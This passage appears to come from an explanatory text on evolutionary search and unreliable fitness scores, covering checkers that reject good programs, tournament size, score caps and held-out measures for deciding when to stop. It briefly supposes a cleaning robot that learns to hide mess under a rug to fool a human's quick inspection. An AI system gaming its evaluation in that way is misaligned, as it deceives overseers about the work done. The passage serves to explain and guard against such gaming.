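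False alarms also do harm. Losing one good program in twenty at random would hardly slow a search, but a checker may be more likely to reject unusual programs. Hodjat's team at first thought their short multiplexer solution was the result of a bug, but it was correct. A checker that made the same mistake would remove the solutions that make an evolutionary search worthwhile.

A human evaluator can be fooled too. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that might learn to hide the mess under a rug if its fitness depends on a human's quick glance at the room. A thorough inspection is harder to fool but takes too much effort to repeat for every candidate, and people who select every generation by hand get tired and bored. Lehman points to methods that learn a fast model of the thorough judgement and use the real one only where it would be most informative. The learned model is another proxy,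 so occasional real judgements are needed to catch its errors.

### Weaker selection and early stopping in practice

Designers can also weaken selection when they do not fully trust the score. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and copies the best one. In a large population, the top candidate leaves on average about as many offspring as there are candidates in a tournament, so reducing the tournament size from seven to two cuts its offspring from about seven to about two.

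Other methods restrict which candidates compete with each other. Lehman and Stanley describe one in which candidates compete only with others whose lineages are about equally old, which would protect a new line of steppers from an established line of divers. Another method groups candidates with similar scores. These methods still select by score within each group, so they can also reach a dead end, though later.

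A designer can instead stop rewarding improvement above some level. Lehman mentions work in machine learning on algorithms that settle for a good enough result, based on the idea that extreme optimisation often causes the side effects. A simple version caps the score. In the earlier example, a robot's score was 10 times its leg speed s, while the true distance was 10s − s² metres. With a cap of 30, robots gain nothing from speeds above 3, where the true distance is 21 metres. But a robot with a speed of 10 also scores 30 and goes nowhere, so random mutations can slowly carry the population towards higher speeds. The designer should therefore stop the run when scores reach the cap, or lower the score again at higher speeds.

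Without a reliable bound on the proxy's error, the designer needs a second measure, not used for selection, to decide when to stop. For example, the designer can save the population every ten generations and either have a person watch a few of the best robots or run those robots on held-out tests. If the score keeps rising while the second measure falls, the designer can go back to an earlier population and correct the score. In a run of 1,000 generations, the designer would check the second measure 100 times. Choosing the best of 100 saved populations by a noisy held-out score overstates the result, so the winner needs a separate test that played no part in deciding when to stop.
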